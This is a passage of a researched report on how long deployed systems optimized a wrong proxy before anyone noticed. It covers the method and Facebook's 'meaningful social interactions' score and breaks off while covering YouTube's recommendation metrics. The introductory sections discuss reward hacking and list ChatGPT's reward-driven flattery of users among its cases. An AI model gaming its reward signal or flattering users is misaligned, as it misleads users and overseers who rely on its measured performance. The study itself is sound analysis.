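# How long deployed AI systems optimized the wrong measure before anyone noticed, and who noticed

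## Proxies, objectives and how to date the discovery of a gap

In machine learning, a proxy is a measurable quantity that engineers use to train, tune or rank a system because they can't directly measure what they want from it. For example, clicks are a proxy for interest, arrests for crime, and taps on a thumbs-up button for good answers. The true objective is what the system's owner says the system is for. The proxy and the objective usually move together at first, which is why someone chose the proxy. A proxy–objective gap is a difference between how well a system does on the proxy and how well it does on the objective. A system can run for years with such a gap before anyone traces the resulting problems to the proxy.

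Seven cases have enough of a public record to date the discovery of a gap between proxy and objective: Facebook's ranking of posts by "meaningful social interactions", YouTube's recommendations, a US health-care score that predicted cost, the hospital software company Epic's sepsis warning, risk scores built on arrests and past fraud investigations, flattery in ChatGPT, and a misdirected reward that led OpenAI's models to use creature metaphors. The dates matter for policy on post-deployment correction, which means releasing a system, watching it in use and repairing its objective when problems show. The harm this approach allows depends on how long a bad objective runs before somebody notices.

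### Why engineers use a stand-in

Proxies enter machine learning through its definition. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) quotes a 1997 textbook definition, under which a program learns when its performance at some tasks, "as measured by P", improves with experience. Learning in this sense requires P, but P has to be a number that a computer can produce millions of times. The usefulness of an answer is not such a number, so a proxy has to stand in for it.

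*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, writes the true objective as a function $r^{*}(x,y)$, the worth of output y for input x. Nobody observes this function, so training uses a proxy reward $\tilde{r}(x,y)$ built from human ratings, labels from another AI or automatic checks. The proxy is misspecified if, for some input, it gives the worse of two answers the higher score. A few such errors do little harm when optimization is weak. Once training favours whatever scores highest, outputs drift toward answers that the proxy ranks too high.

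Nobody can check a system against a function they can't observe, so the true objective in each case is taken to be what the owner has said it is, in public or in its own documents. This is a weaker standard, because owners also want revenue and do not always say so. Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), a guide to measuring bias in algorithms, tells owners to articulate the ideal target "before we ever touch the data". An owner who does this leaves a statement that anyone can later compare with the proxy.

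In a chatbot the proxy is usually a combination of reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how trainers give the model a prompt, rate its responses according to these signals, and update the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. Someone also has to decide how much weight each signal gets, and OpenAI says this shapes the model's behaviour along with the choice of signals. A change in the weighting may therefore be enough to open a gap, even if no one adds a bad signal.

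Search and recommendation companies rely heavily on A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to random groups of users and compare chosen metrics. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes the practice at Microsoft. Each user stays in one group for the whole test, the site logs what people do, and Microsoft uses an agreed metric, the Overall Evaluation Criterion, to decide which version to ship. On its real-estate site the criterion was average revenue per user, and the best of six designs for a search box raised it by almost 10%. Because users were assigned at random, this is strong evidence that the design caused the rise, but the test gives no evidence about effects that nobody chose to measure.

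The same paper has an example from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, where a bug in an experiment served people very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives had made query share and revenue per search their top long-term goals, so on paper this was a triumph. People who could not find what they wanted searched again, and next to bad results the ads looked relatively good, so they clicked on more of them. Kohavi and colleagues then take the query count apart:

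queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

The design of the test fixes the number of users. Sessions per user should go up, since satisfied people come back. Queries per session should mostly go down, because people stop searching once they find the answer, though it also goes down when they give up. The total number of queries combines these measures, so a rise can be good or bad. Bing made sessions per user a key part of its criterion. Kohavi, Tang and Xu's textbook chapter *Introduction and Motivation* adds that Bing weighs revenue against such measures because revenue alone could lead a company to fill its site with ads. Sessions per user is a better proxy, but still a proxy. The Bing bug was also easy to recognize as a fault, whereas a change that made results slightly worse would presumably have passed as a success.

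The general pattern is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Marilyn Strathern in 1997. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) gives a statistical version of the law. As extreme errors in the proxy become more common relative to extreme successes, selecting the top scores becomes useless and then lowers the average value of the real goal.

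### Why the gap stays out of sight

According to the reward-hacking survey, a high proxy reward does go with real quality early in training. The link fails later, when optimization has moved the system into outputs unlike those people used to build the proxy. The owner has therefore already seen valid evidence that the proxy works, and the dashboard shows it still rising after the link fails. The dashboard doesn't show the decline in real quality, which people used a proxy for because it was hard to measure.

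Bajaj (2026) formally defines this state in *Evaluation Blindness*. The variable δ equals 1 if at least one of the owner's running measurements leaves its normal range while the system is failing, and 0 if none does. A failure with δ = 0 continues until someone adds a measurement, the harm shows up elsewhere, or a person reads the outputs. Bajaj calls the blindness incidental when a suitable measurement was possible but nobody had deployed it, and structural when no function of the available signals could have revealed the failure.

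Of 36 public incidents that Bajaj collected, 19 were silent, meaning that no alert fired and people discovered them through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. I would not rely much on this figure.

Bajaj assigned the labels alone. A second engineer relabelled 20 of the incidents, but only by type of failure, not by how the failure was discovered. The set also includes failures that have little to do with a proxy, such as a lawyer filing citations that ChatGPT had made up.

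The usual test of a predictive system can miss a poor proxy. Engineers hold back some of the historical records and count how often the model's predictions match the labels there. If the labels are a poor stand-in for what matters, the held-back ones are poor in the same way, and the model can still score very well. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute blames this "label-matching" idea of accuracy for letting the bias persist, because the quantity that decision-makers care about is not in the dataset and somebody has to infer it from knowledge of the field. Based on examples from health care, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, likewise call racial bias from a mismeasured proxy "harder to detect" than bias from other sources.

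### Five dates and three lags

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) is the nearest precedent for dating such discoveries. It covers 40 campaigns against algorithmic systems, with timelines built to the month from news reports, research papers, social media posts and court documents. Its phases include discovery, diagnosis and dissemination, which can be far apart. Jordan's government launched Takaful, an algorithm that allocates cash benefits, in May 2019. Human Rights Watch began interviewing residents about it in October 2021 and published its findings in June 2023. Tessa, a chatbot of the US National Eating Disorders Association, ran for 15 months before an activist's screenshots of its dieting advice spread online in May 2023. The association announced the shutdown two days later.

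Five dates describe each of the seven cases. The start of deployment is when the owner began using the proxy on real people, which may be well after the product launched. A warning is a sign or statement that something is wrong, with no evidence yet tying it to the proxy. Diagnosis is the first time someone ties the harm to the proxy with evidence. Johnson and colleagues use the word more loosely, for any gathering of evidence about a system and its effects. By the stricter definition, Tessa had a warning but never a diagnosis, because the screenshots showed bad advice but not what in the design caused it. Public disclosure is when the diagnosis reaches the public. Correction is a change that removes or reduces the gap, including withdrawing the system.

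The detection lag is the time from the start of deployment to diagnosis, the disclosure lag is the time from diagnosis to public knowledge, and the correction lag is the time from diagnosis to correction. When the diagnosis is itself a publication, the disclosure lag is zero. The disclosure and correction lags both start at diagnosis, so adding them would count their overlap twice.

In an invented example, a company says its language app is meant to bring learners to conversational level, but the app picks each person's next exercise to maximize lessons completed per day. People finish easy exercises faster, so the app assigns more and more easy ones.

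| Date | Event | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | A tester remarks that the trial version feels too easy | Warning before launch |
| March 2019 | The company starts selecting exercises by lessons completed | Start of deployment |
| June 2020 | Users complain on a forum that they have stopped learning | First warning in use |
| March 2021 | An analyst at the company finds that these learners finish more lessons and do worse on a speaking test than a group on the old selection | Diagnosis |
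| September 2021 | A newspaper prints the leaked analysis | Public disclosure |
| December 2021 | The company caps the share of easy exercises | Partial correction |
| March 2023 | Speaking-test results replace lessons completed as the target | Full correction |

The detection lag is 24 months and the disclosure lag is six months. The correction lag is nine months to the partial fix and 24 months to the full one. Learners spent 33 months under the unmodified proxy, and for most of that time no one had evidence of the fault.

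This report records the tester's remark but does not count it as detection, because post-deployment correction relies on people noticing faults in use. The company heard the tester's doubt and released the system anyway, which is evidence of how it weighs doubts.

A diagnosis needs evidence, from the system itself or the data it runs on, that the score has stopped tracking the goal. A known theoretical weakness is not enough. Any reader of Goodhart could have predicted in 2018 that the number of lessons completed would stop tracking learning, and if such predictions counted, no system would ever have a detection lag. By the same rule, Kohavi and colleagues' 2012 findings about Bing do not diagnose a problem in any other company's ranking.

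A partial fix gets its own date, separate from the full fix. If it counted as the full fix, the owner's first small step would end the measured period too early. If it were ignored, a useful early repair would be missing from the record. An announced change counts only once it takes effect.

Where sources conflict or give only a year, this report gives a range of dates and explains why. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, used language models and a written codebook to date 9,001 AI incidents, and their rules allow a "no later than" date when the record shows harm already under way. They also separate the start of the harm from the date a database lists for the incident. Where they knew both, the database date was a median of 117 days later, and the delay for the middle half of incidents ranged from 5 to 485 days. Their codebook generally forbids treating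 a product's release as the start of harm. This report measures the detection lag from deployment, because the proxy is in use from that day, so the lag can overstate how long the gap harmed people.

### Who noticed, and who made the finding count

Internal researchers are best placed to find a gap, since they have the logs and can run the analyst's comparison from the example. Their findings may stay internal unless someone leaks them. Users see single outputs and rarely the pattern. Business partners, such as publishers or advertisers, may see the effect in their own figures. Journalists can collect complaints and documents. Academics and outside auditors can measure the gap properly if they are given data, but often they are not. Johnson and colleagues found that outsiders could not freely query systems that officials run internally. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers got round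 this by having home-care nurses fill in assessments, then using them to estimate how a proposed algorithm would affect 1,200 patients.

Each case records separately who noticed the fault and who got the owner to act on it. People with darker skin found that virtual backgrounds on the video-call service Zoom worked badly for them, and some said so on Twitter; Zoom responded when one of the posts went viral. Oregon's human services department spent four years piloting a system that predicted child maltreatment, then halted the pilot two weeks after an Associated Press story. Identifying who got an owner to act requires a judgment about cause, which is sometimes uncertain because few of the owners in the 40 campaigns publicly explained their decisions.

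Start dates are the weakest part of the method. The earliest document that shows a proxy in use gives only the latest possible start date, so if the system was already running before then, the measured lag is too short. Diagnoses that stayed inside a company make the lag look too long, because the first published finding then looks like the first finding. Incident collections have their own biases, and they omit gaps that nobody has found. Because the lags of those gaps are still growing, the known cases cannot establish the typical lag.

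## Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" score, 2018–2021

Facebook announced this proxy on the day it went into use, so the case has a firmer start date than most. On 11 January 2018 the company began to change how it ordered posts in News Feed, the personal scroll people see when they open Facebook (Reuters, in Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed 'More Meaningful'*, 2018). Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that Facebook would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show those posts higher up. Friends and family would gain space in the feed, and publishers would lose some. Facebook wanted more of what it called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and by then it already had a formula for counting them.

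### Two aims for one change

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said the change was meant to strengthen ties between users and improve their well-being. According to Hagey and Horwitz's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, he cited research that passive consumption, especially of video, was worse for people than interacting with others. He expected time spent on Facebook to fall. Mosseri said in an interview, quoted in Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, that the company had been slightly overvaluing time spent. The new score was therefore partly a fix for that older proxy.

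Hagey and Horwitz, reporters at the Wall Street Journal, found another motive for the score in internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and people had been posting less about their own lives for years. Staff feared that users would eventually stop using Facebook. They never really worked out why the numbers fell, as one data scientist admitted in 2020, but they suspected that professional video had crowded out posts from individuals. The score was supposed to bring back comments and original posts.

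The public aim is the true objective in this case. The score did fairly well on the internal aim, which matters for what came later. In tests from August 2018, it slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. The score also brought gains on the public aim. Users found posts shared by close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances, and the posts from close connections were also more trustworthy.

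### How the points added up

Facebook's data scientists built the first version in just over a month at the end of 2017, according to an internal note that Metz describes. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also studied experiments in which some posts got extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how much more people would post in return. From this they set points for the first half of 2018:

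| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji such as "love" or "angry", or a reshare with no added text | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had at least five distinct words or symbols. For messages and reshares, a photo or video was also enough. Replies to event invitations earned points as well, though the two press accounts differ on how many. Facebook then multiplied the points by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. If interaction $i$ has $w_i$ points and the relationship has multiplier $m_i$, a post's total is

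$$S=\sum_i w_i m_i$$

A post's total score does not depend on what anybody wrote. In an invented example, a woman posts a photo of her new baby, and a political page posts a message mocking the other party. The example assumes a multiplier of 1 for responses from the woman's friends and 0.3 for responses to the political post, which all come from strangers.

| | Baby photo | Political sneer |
|---|---|---|
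| Likes | 100 × 1 = 100 | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| "Angry" reactions | 0 | 20 × 5 = 100 |
| Plain reshares | 0 | 10 × 5 = 50 |
| Significant comments | 2 × 30 = 60 | 20 × 30 = 600 |
| Sum before the multiplier | 160 | 760 |
| After the multiplier | 160 | 228 |

The sneering post scores higher with 60 interactions than the other does with 102, even though the formula heavily discounts interactions from strangers. If the 60 strangers had only liked it, it would have scored 18. Most of its points come from people arguing in the comments.

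Facebook predicted meaningful social interactions (MSI) for each viewer and combined these predictions with many other signals, more than 10,000 by its own account. It also gave a post credit for the comments and shares that it expected further down a chain of reshares. Staff called this part "downstream MSI" and later focused their repairs on it.

Facebook's surveys before launch could hardly have caught the problem in the example. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society told CNN that the note doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. The answers Facebook got didn't fully match the formula, since many respondents placed little value on having their posts reshared. A spokeswoman said the company also ran three tests on a subset of users before launch, but it's unclear whether any measured hostility or well-being.

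### What the staff learned, and when

In the summer of 2018, Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. This counts only as a warning, because users' dissatisfaction doesn't show what in the ranking is at fault.

That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official a much more specific complaint. He said the most divisive material was going viral, which gave publishers a reason to make more of it. A BuzzFeed list about things white people are guilty of saying had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its pieces on self-care and animals struggled. He wrote that "MSI ranking isn't actually rewarding content that drives meaningful social interactions". Peretti relied on BuzzFeed's own figures and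 on what he saw of other publishers. He also had an interest in the matter, because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018. His explanation was probably right, but the email is best classed as a warning.

Within weeks Facebook had evidence of its own. In a November 2018 memo titled "Does Facebook reward outrage?", a researcher reported that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments. The researcher also examined 13 other popular publishers and sites, found that the problem went far beyond BuzzFeed, and concluded that the financial incentives created by Facebook's algorithms did not appear to be "aligned with our mission". The memo is the earliest dated document in which someone used the system's data to argue that the ranking had diverged from its purpose. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the researcher related comments to clicks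 and did not compare the new ranking with the old one.

The next document, an internal report of 1 April 2019, refers directly to the ranking change, but its evidence is weaker. Facebook researchers had collected complaints from political parties in Europe. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had taken its posts from half negative to 80% negative, and Spanish parties said harsh attacks on opponents were what worked. Parties in Taiwan and India told the researchers similar things. Parties have a reason to blame an algorithm for their own insults, so these statements deserve some skepticism. Hagey and Horwitz also cite an outside count in which insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017, before the ranking change.

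Also in April 2019, a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", posts that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original poster. By then staff had both an explanation and a fix to try, so November 2018 to April 2019 is a reasonable range for the diagnosis. If a diagnosis requires an experiment, the date moves to the tests that came before the first repair, in spring 2020.

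Facebook was much faster to notice and handle a different fault in the score, which was that relying on it could lose the company users. In April 2018, three months after launch, Facebook found that relying on MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used its Android app each day. By the end of September it had identified 11 countries where it mixed MSI with more recommended video. Early in 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimizing for MSI no longer helped increase visits.

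### Repairs, and a refusal

In early tests, data scientists reduced the weight of downstream MSI on civic and health posts, and false content spread less. Facebook adopted the change for those two categories in the spring of 2020. The integrity team, whose job was to improve the quality of content, then asked to extend it. Anna Stepanov, who led that work, briefed Zuckerberg and wrote in an April 2020 memo that he was open to testing but didn't think the company "could go broad". "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact," she wrote, which meant that Facebook judged the fix by how much it lowered the score being fixed.

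Zuckerberg had responded similarly before. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) describes a proposal called Sparing Sharing, which would have limited the influence of hyperactive users. Zuckerberg approved it after cutting its weight by 80% and, according to people briefed on the meeting, asked staff not to bring him something like that again. In September 2018, around the time of Peretti's email, managers told the News Feed team that priorities were moving from "societal good to individual value". The November memo came soon after this change, which had made its subject a lower priority.

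Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, using the same documents, that Facebook had made each emoji reaction worth five likes in 2017, before MSI existed. In public it said only that reactions counted "a little more than likes". One employee suspected early on that favouring controversial posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. Facebook lowered the weight to four in 2018. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

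By July 2019 staff were circulating a proposal to cut the weight of several reactions to that of a like or to zero, but a plan to do so worldwide fell through at the last minute. Another attempt later that year also failed. In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of all reactions to 1.5, and in September it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Metz dates this last change to around 1 October, based on an advance notice to staff. Metz also quotes a July 2020 document in which staff asked the communications department whether zero or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable".

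After this change, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, without the drop in activity on Facebook that executives had worried about.

The angry emoji was probably a smaller part of the problem than the headlines suggested. Reason (2021) objected that "love" had carried the same weight as "angry" and was used about 25 times as often. The arithmetic is right. Even at five points each, the 429 million angry clicks a week came to about 2.1 billion points, against 55 billion from "love" and 63 billion from likes. But sitewide totals don't show how much the emoji mattered, because angry reactions clustered on the posts Facebook least wanted to promote. Comments were the larger flaw in the score. With "angry" set to zero and everything else unchanged, the sneer in the example still scores 198, more than the baby photo.

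Facebook could also hold back bad posts by cutting their scores after the ranking had boosted them. In April 2019 it began doing this to posts with an unusual share of angry reactions, but the documents don't make clear where the demotion applied or what it did. That year a data scientist discovered that the scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, but a handful scored as high as a billion, and those stayed at the top of the feed even when their scores were halved.

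The last repair applied to political content in general, which Facebook began testing ways to show less of in February 2021. *Political Content in Feeds* (Stepanov and Gupta, 2021), a dated log, records that on 31 August the company began gradually expanding tests that put less weight on how likely someone was to comment on or share a political post, and more on how likely they were to dislike it. This was close to what Zuckerberg had declined to do broadly 16 months earlier. The company credited user surveys, and the tests followed criticism of Facebook's role in the run-up to the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. It made the change worldwide on 19 July 2022. In April 2023 it said it was still moving political posts away from engagement ranking and towards survey answers about what people found informative or worth their time.

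In January 2025 the company, by then renamed Meta, announced that it was replacing that policy. *Our Approach to Political Content*, updated in September 2025, says that after years of testing Meta will treat politics "more like other types of content" and may recommend it from accounts people don't follow. Meta has not published the weights, so it's unclear whether comments and shares on political posts regained their old value. If they did, the 2022 fix lasted about two and a half years.

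### How the findings became public

Facebook published none of this research. Frances Haugen, a product manager there, decided to act after the company disbanded its Civic Integrity unit on 2 December 2020, according to the investors' complaint in *In re Meta Platforms, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2022). Before leaving, she gathered thousands of pages of internal research, which she gave to the Wall Street Journal, Congress and the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The Journal began its series, the Facebook Files, on 13 September 2021 and published Hagey and Horwitz's article on MSI two days later. Haugen revealed her identity on 3 October and then testified to Congress. Later that month, a consortium of 17 news organizations published more articles based on redacted copies of the documents. The news site Gizmodo has since published dozens of the documents, with redactions. *Here's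 What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists several of these on the MSI metric.

The public had some earlier hints. Nieman Lab (2021) recalled a 2019 report by outsiders who had found divisive topics and "angry" reactions rising after the change. They could see the reactions but not the points assigned to them, so their report warned the public without identifying the cause. Horwitz and Seetharaman's article of 26 May 2020 went further, quoting a slide from a 2018 internal presentation: "Our algorithms exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness". The article described engagement-based ranking as a whole but did not give the MSI formula. Counting it as the disclosure would shorten the disclosure lag by 16 months.

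### The lags

The detection lag, counted in calendar months from January 2018, is 10 months if the November 2018 memo counts as the diagnosis and 15 months if the April 2019 report does. The table gives the other lags for both dates.

| Event | From November 2018 | From April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Civic and health posts repaired (spring 2020) | 16–18 months | 11–13 months |
| "Angry" set to zero (September 2020) | 22 months | 17 months |
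| Political tests widened (August 2021) | 33 months | 28 months |
| Public disclosure (September 2021) | 34 months | 29 months |
| Political change made worldwide (July 2022) | 44 months | 39 months |

All the corrections are partial. There is no documented date on which Facebook stopped favouring comments and reshares for ordinary posts. Facebook acted first on civic and health posts, but it had already used the unmodified score on them for 26 to 28 months, including 11 to 18 months after the problem was diagnosed.

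The January 2018 start date may be too late. A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was not a "sea change", because the earlier ranking had already counted likes, comments and shares. If so, part of the gap began before 2018, and the detection lag is underestimated. The reaction weights support this, since they date from sometime in 2017. Staff confirmed the fault in 2019, so the detection lag for that part of the formula was roughly two years.

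Users and a publisher were the first to raise concerns, Facebook's researchers supplied the evidence, and people inside the company made the early fixes. Haugen's leak made the findings public, but it came after most of the repairs, so it can't have prompted them.

### Facebook's reply and the election experiments

Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone answered the Journal: "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." He said partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. In a statement to Fox Business (*Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*), the company added that engaging with friends and family on its platform was better for well-being than the alternative. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people will find some way to exploit any optimization, and that the integrity team was there to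 find and reduce such problems.

Stone was rebutting a broader claim than the one in the memos, where Facebook's researchers argued that the score rewarded outrage and that publishers and political parties had adapted to it. Backstrom's reply is more relevant because it amounts to a defence of correcting systems after deployment. The integrity team found the problem but needed Zuckerberg's permission to fix it.

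During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta tested whether the promoted material changed people's politics. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users feeds that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms and were less active. They saw more political content and more untrustworthy content on both platforms, but less uncivil language and fewer slurs on Facebook.

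In a companion experiment, *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), the team removed all reshared posts from the Facebook feeds of a random group of consenting US users for three months. These users saw far less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources. They also clicked and reacted less, and knew less about the news by the end. Neither experiment detectably changed political attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said in Inquirer Technology's *Facebook's algorithm not influencing beliefs, study finds* that the research added to evidence that social media does little to cause harmful polarization.

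These randomized experiments are strong evidence against the idea that the feed was making individual Americans more partisan over a few months. They are much weaker evidence that the 2018 score was harmless, because the comparison was with a partly repaired feed. By the autumn of 2020 Facebook had already reduced downstream MSI for civic and health posts and stopped counting "angry".

The experiments also did not measure whether the score changed what parties and publishers posted, the effect that worried the researchers most in April 2019. Changing one user's feed does not change what a Polish party decides to post. If the score had pushed parties and publishers towards attacks, both groups of users could have seen those attacks, and comparing the groups would have missed the effect.

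The experiment's results on feed content partly support Facebook's data scientists, who had blamed reshares for spreading misinformation and toxic content. Removing reshares did reduce untrustworthy news in the feed. It also reduced clicks and reactions, which gives Zuckerberg's caution some basis, but removing every reshare is a much more drastic step than the one he turned down.

A later study on X, formerly Twitter, makes it harder to generalize from the null results. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a language model to find posts that were hostile to the other party or to democratic norms, and moved them up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people for 10 days during the 2024 campaign. Feelings towards the other party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale. The effect is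 small and comes from a different platform, but the study targeted hostile posts directly, which neither of the 2020 experiments did.

None of these studies tested whether users gained the well-being that Zuckerberg had promised. Meta studied well-being in 2020 in Project Mercury, which became public through court filings in a lawsuit by US school districts. People who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The filings allege that Meta then stopped the research. Meta disputes this account and calls the method flawed, according to KSL's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, court filings allege*. Even if the results are sound, the study compared using Facebook with not using it, so it can't isolate the effect of the ranking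 formula.

The litigation has not changed the MSI dates so far. In August 2026, about a week into the trial, Meta agreed to pay more than $18 billion to settle a case that 29 state attorneys general had brought over harm to teenagers. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta settles landmark lawsuit for $18B*, notes that a full trial could have revealed more about the company's operations. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* (October 2026) describes papers that also concern teenagers' mental health, so the November 2018 memo remains the earliest dated diagnosis of the score.

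## YouTube's move from views to watch time to satisfaction surveys, 2012–2019

YouTube has changed the main proxy behind its recommendations twice. The company itself found the fault in counting clicks and fixed it quickly. The fault in watch time, which replaced clicks in 2012, was much harder to identify, and researchers still disagree about how much harm it did.

### Clicks

YouTube started building its recommendation system in 2008 and at first ranked videos by overall popularity. By early 2012, the suggestions beside the player and on the homepage depended on how many clicks a video got. In a March 2012 blog post, *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos*, YouTube compared this to suggesting a TV show because many people had briefly flipped to the channel. It said that from the following week time watched would be the leading signal, though clicks would still count. In October, YouTube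 made the same change to its search results.

Ranking videos by clicks had rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In a 2021 account of the recommendation system for YouTube, the engineer Cristos Goodrow says the company discovered this in 2011. He gives the example of a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights who clicks on video after video that seems to show the match, but finds only people in bedrooms talking about it.

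An invented example shows how the two proxies treat such videos. YouTube suggests each of two videos 1,000 times:

| | Misleading thumbnail | Accurate thumbnail |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 100 | 40 |
| Average time watched | 10 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Total time watched | about 17 minutes | 200 minutes |

The misleading video gets 2.5 times as many clicks as the other video but only one-twelfth as much watch time. YouTube's engineers could make this comparison without asking viewers anything, because the site already logged both the click and the exit. The disappointment also came within seconds, to the same person who had clicked, so this gap between proxy and objective was easier to see than most.

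YouTube accepted an immediate 20% drop in views when it switched to watch time. It said in August 2012 that total viewing time had risen immediately. Softpedia, a software news site, reported that the average time per video had risen from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95, but that total time on the site had fallen. YouTube had the logs, but it also had a reason to present the change as a success. Softpedia dates the shift to the start of the year, so watch time may have been in use a couple of months before the March announcement.

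If click ranking began with the system in 2008, YouTube took two to four years to notice the fault, or less if click ranking started later. The company fixed it three to 14 months after that, depending on when in 2011 it noticed. YouTube told the public about the fault and the fix in the same post.

### Watch time

In the August 2012 post, YouTube said it trusted watch time because if people watched more, "it signals to us that they're happier". It also said that more watching meant more revenue for video makers. YouTube was optimizing for how much a video added to the whole viewing session, so making a video longer or shorter would not by itself help. This also meant a video that kept people on the site scored well whatever their reason for staying.

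YouTube claimed that watch time grew 50% a year after 2012, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) reported "dramatic performance improvements" from deep learning.

According to Goodrow, YouTube noticed sensationalist tabloid videos on people's homepages in 2015 and demoted them. Watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months when it demoted this kind of content, compared with having no limits. The ranking had been giving up some later viewing for immediate viewing, so it was failing even to maximize watch time. YouTube could detect this with its existing metric, but that metric would not have shown whether a viewer regretted an evening spent watching.

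### Satisfaction

To account for viewing that people regretted, YouTube turned to surveys that ask them to rate a video from one to five stars. Only time spent on videos rated four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime". Few people answer, so a model predicts how everyone else would rate the videos they watch, and engineers hold back some real answers from the model's training to check its predictions.

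YouTube has been vague about when it began optimizing for satisfaction. A spokeswoman told Bergen and Shaw (*YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’*, 2019) that YouTube changed the algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", measured by surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. In January 2019 YouTube wrote that it had switched from views to satisfaction "a few years ago" in response to clickbait. In that account, YouTube left out the roughly four years when watch time was the main measure, and credited surveys with a fix for clickbait that it had credited to watch time in its 2012 posts.

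YouTube continued to use engagement signals. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, a 2019 paper by Google engineers, describes a model for YouTube's "watch next" panel that predicts both engagement, such as clicks and how far people get into a video, and satisfaction, such as likes and ratings. YouTube has not published the weights it gives these predictions.

*Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020), a study of an unnamed large Google recommender, found that users answered only about 2% of surveys and that satisfied users answered more often, so the raw results overstate satisfaction. Suppose 1,000 pleased and 1,000 displeased viewers each get a survey, and 3% of the pleased and 1% of the displeased respond. The company receives 30 good ratings and 10 bad ones, so 75% of the ratings are good when the true share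 is half. The engineers corrected for this by predicting each person's chance of responding, $p$, and weighting each answer by $1/p$. In the example, 30/0.03 and 10/0.01 both come to 1,000, which restores the balance. In a live A/B test, ranking with the corrected predictions reduced dissatisfying experiences.

Reweighting the metrics doesn't help when viewers are satisfied by harmful videos. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, pointed out to Bergen and Shaw that Red Ice TV, a channel whose critics say it promotes white supremacy, had over 30 times more likes than dislikes on its latest five videos. Goodrow acknowledges that someone may be "very satisfied" by flat-earth videos, but writes that YouTube still doesn't want to recommend them. By April 2019 the company had another internal metric, "quality watch time", but had not yet settled how it worked. More recently a YouTube director, quoted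 by the marketing news site PPC Land, said the aim was long-term value to the user and that no metric was a good indicator of value on its own.

### Chaslot's warnings and the press

Guillaume Chaslot is the best-known critic of the watch-time ranking. In *The Toxic Potential of YouTube's Feedback Loop* (Chaslot, 2019), he writes that he worked on the recommendation engine from 2010 to 2011 and that one of his main tasks was to increase the time people spent on YouTube. He told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that he had noticed the algorithms promoting flat-earth and anti-vaccine videos and proposed tools to get people out of their filter bubbles. He says that a manager advised him against this work, that he continued, and that the company fired him. Google did not address the claim about his dismissal when MIT Technology Review (2018) asked.

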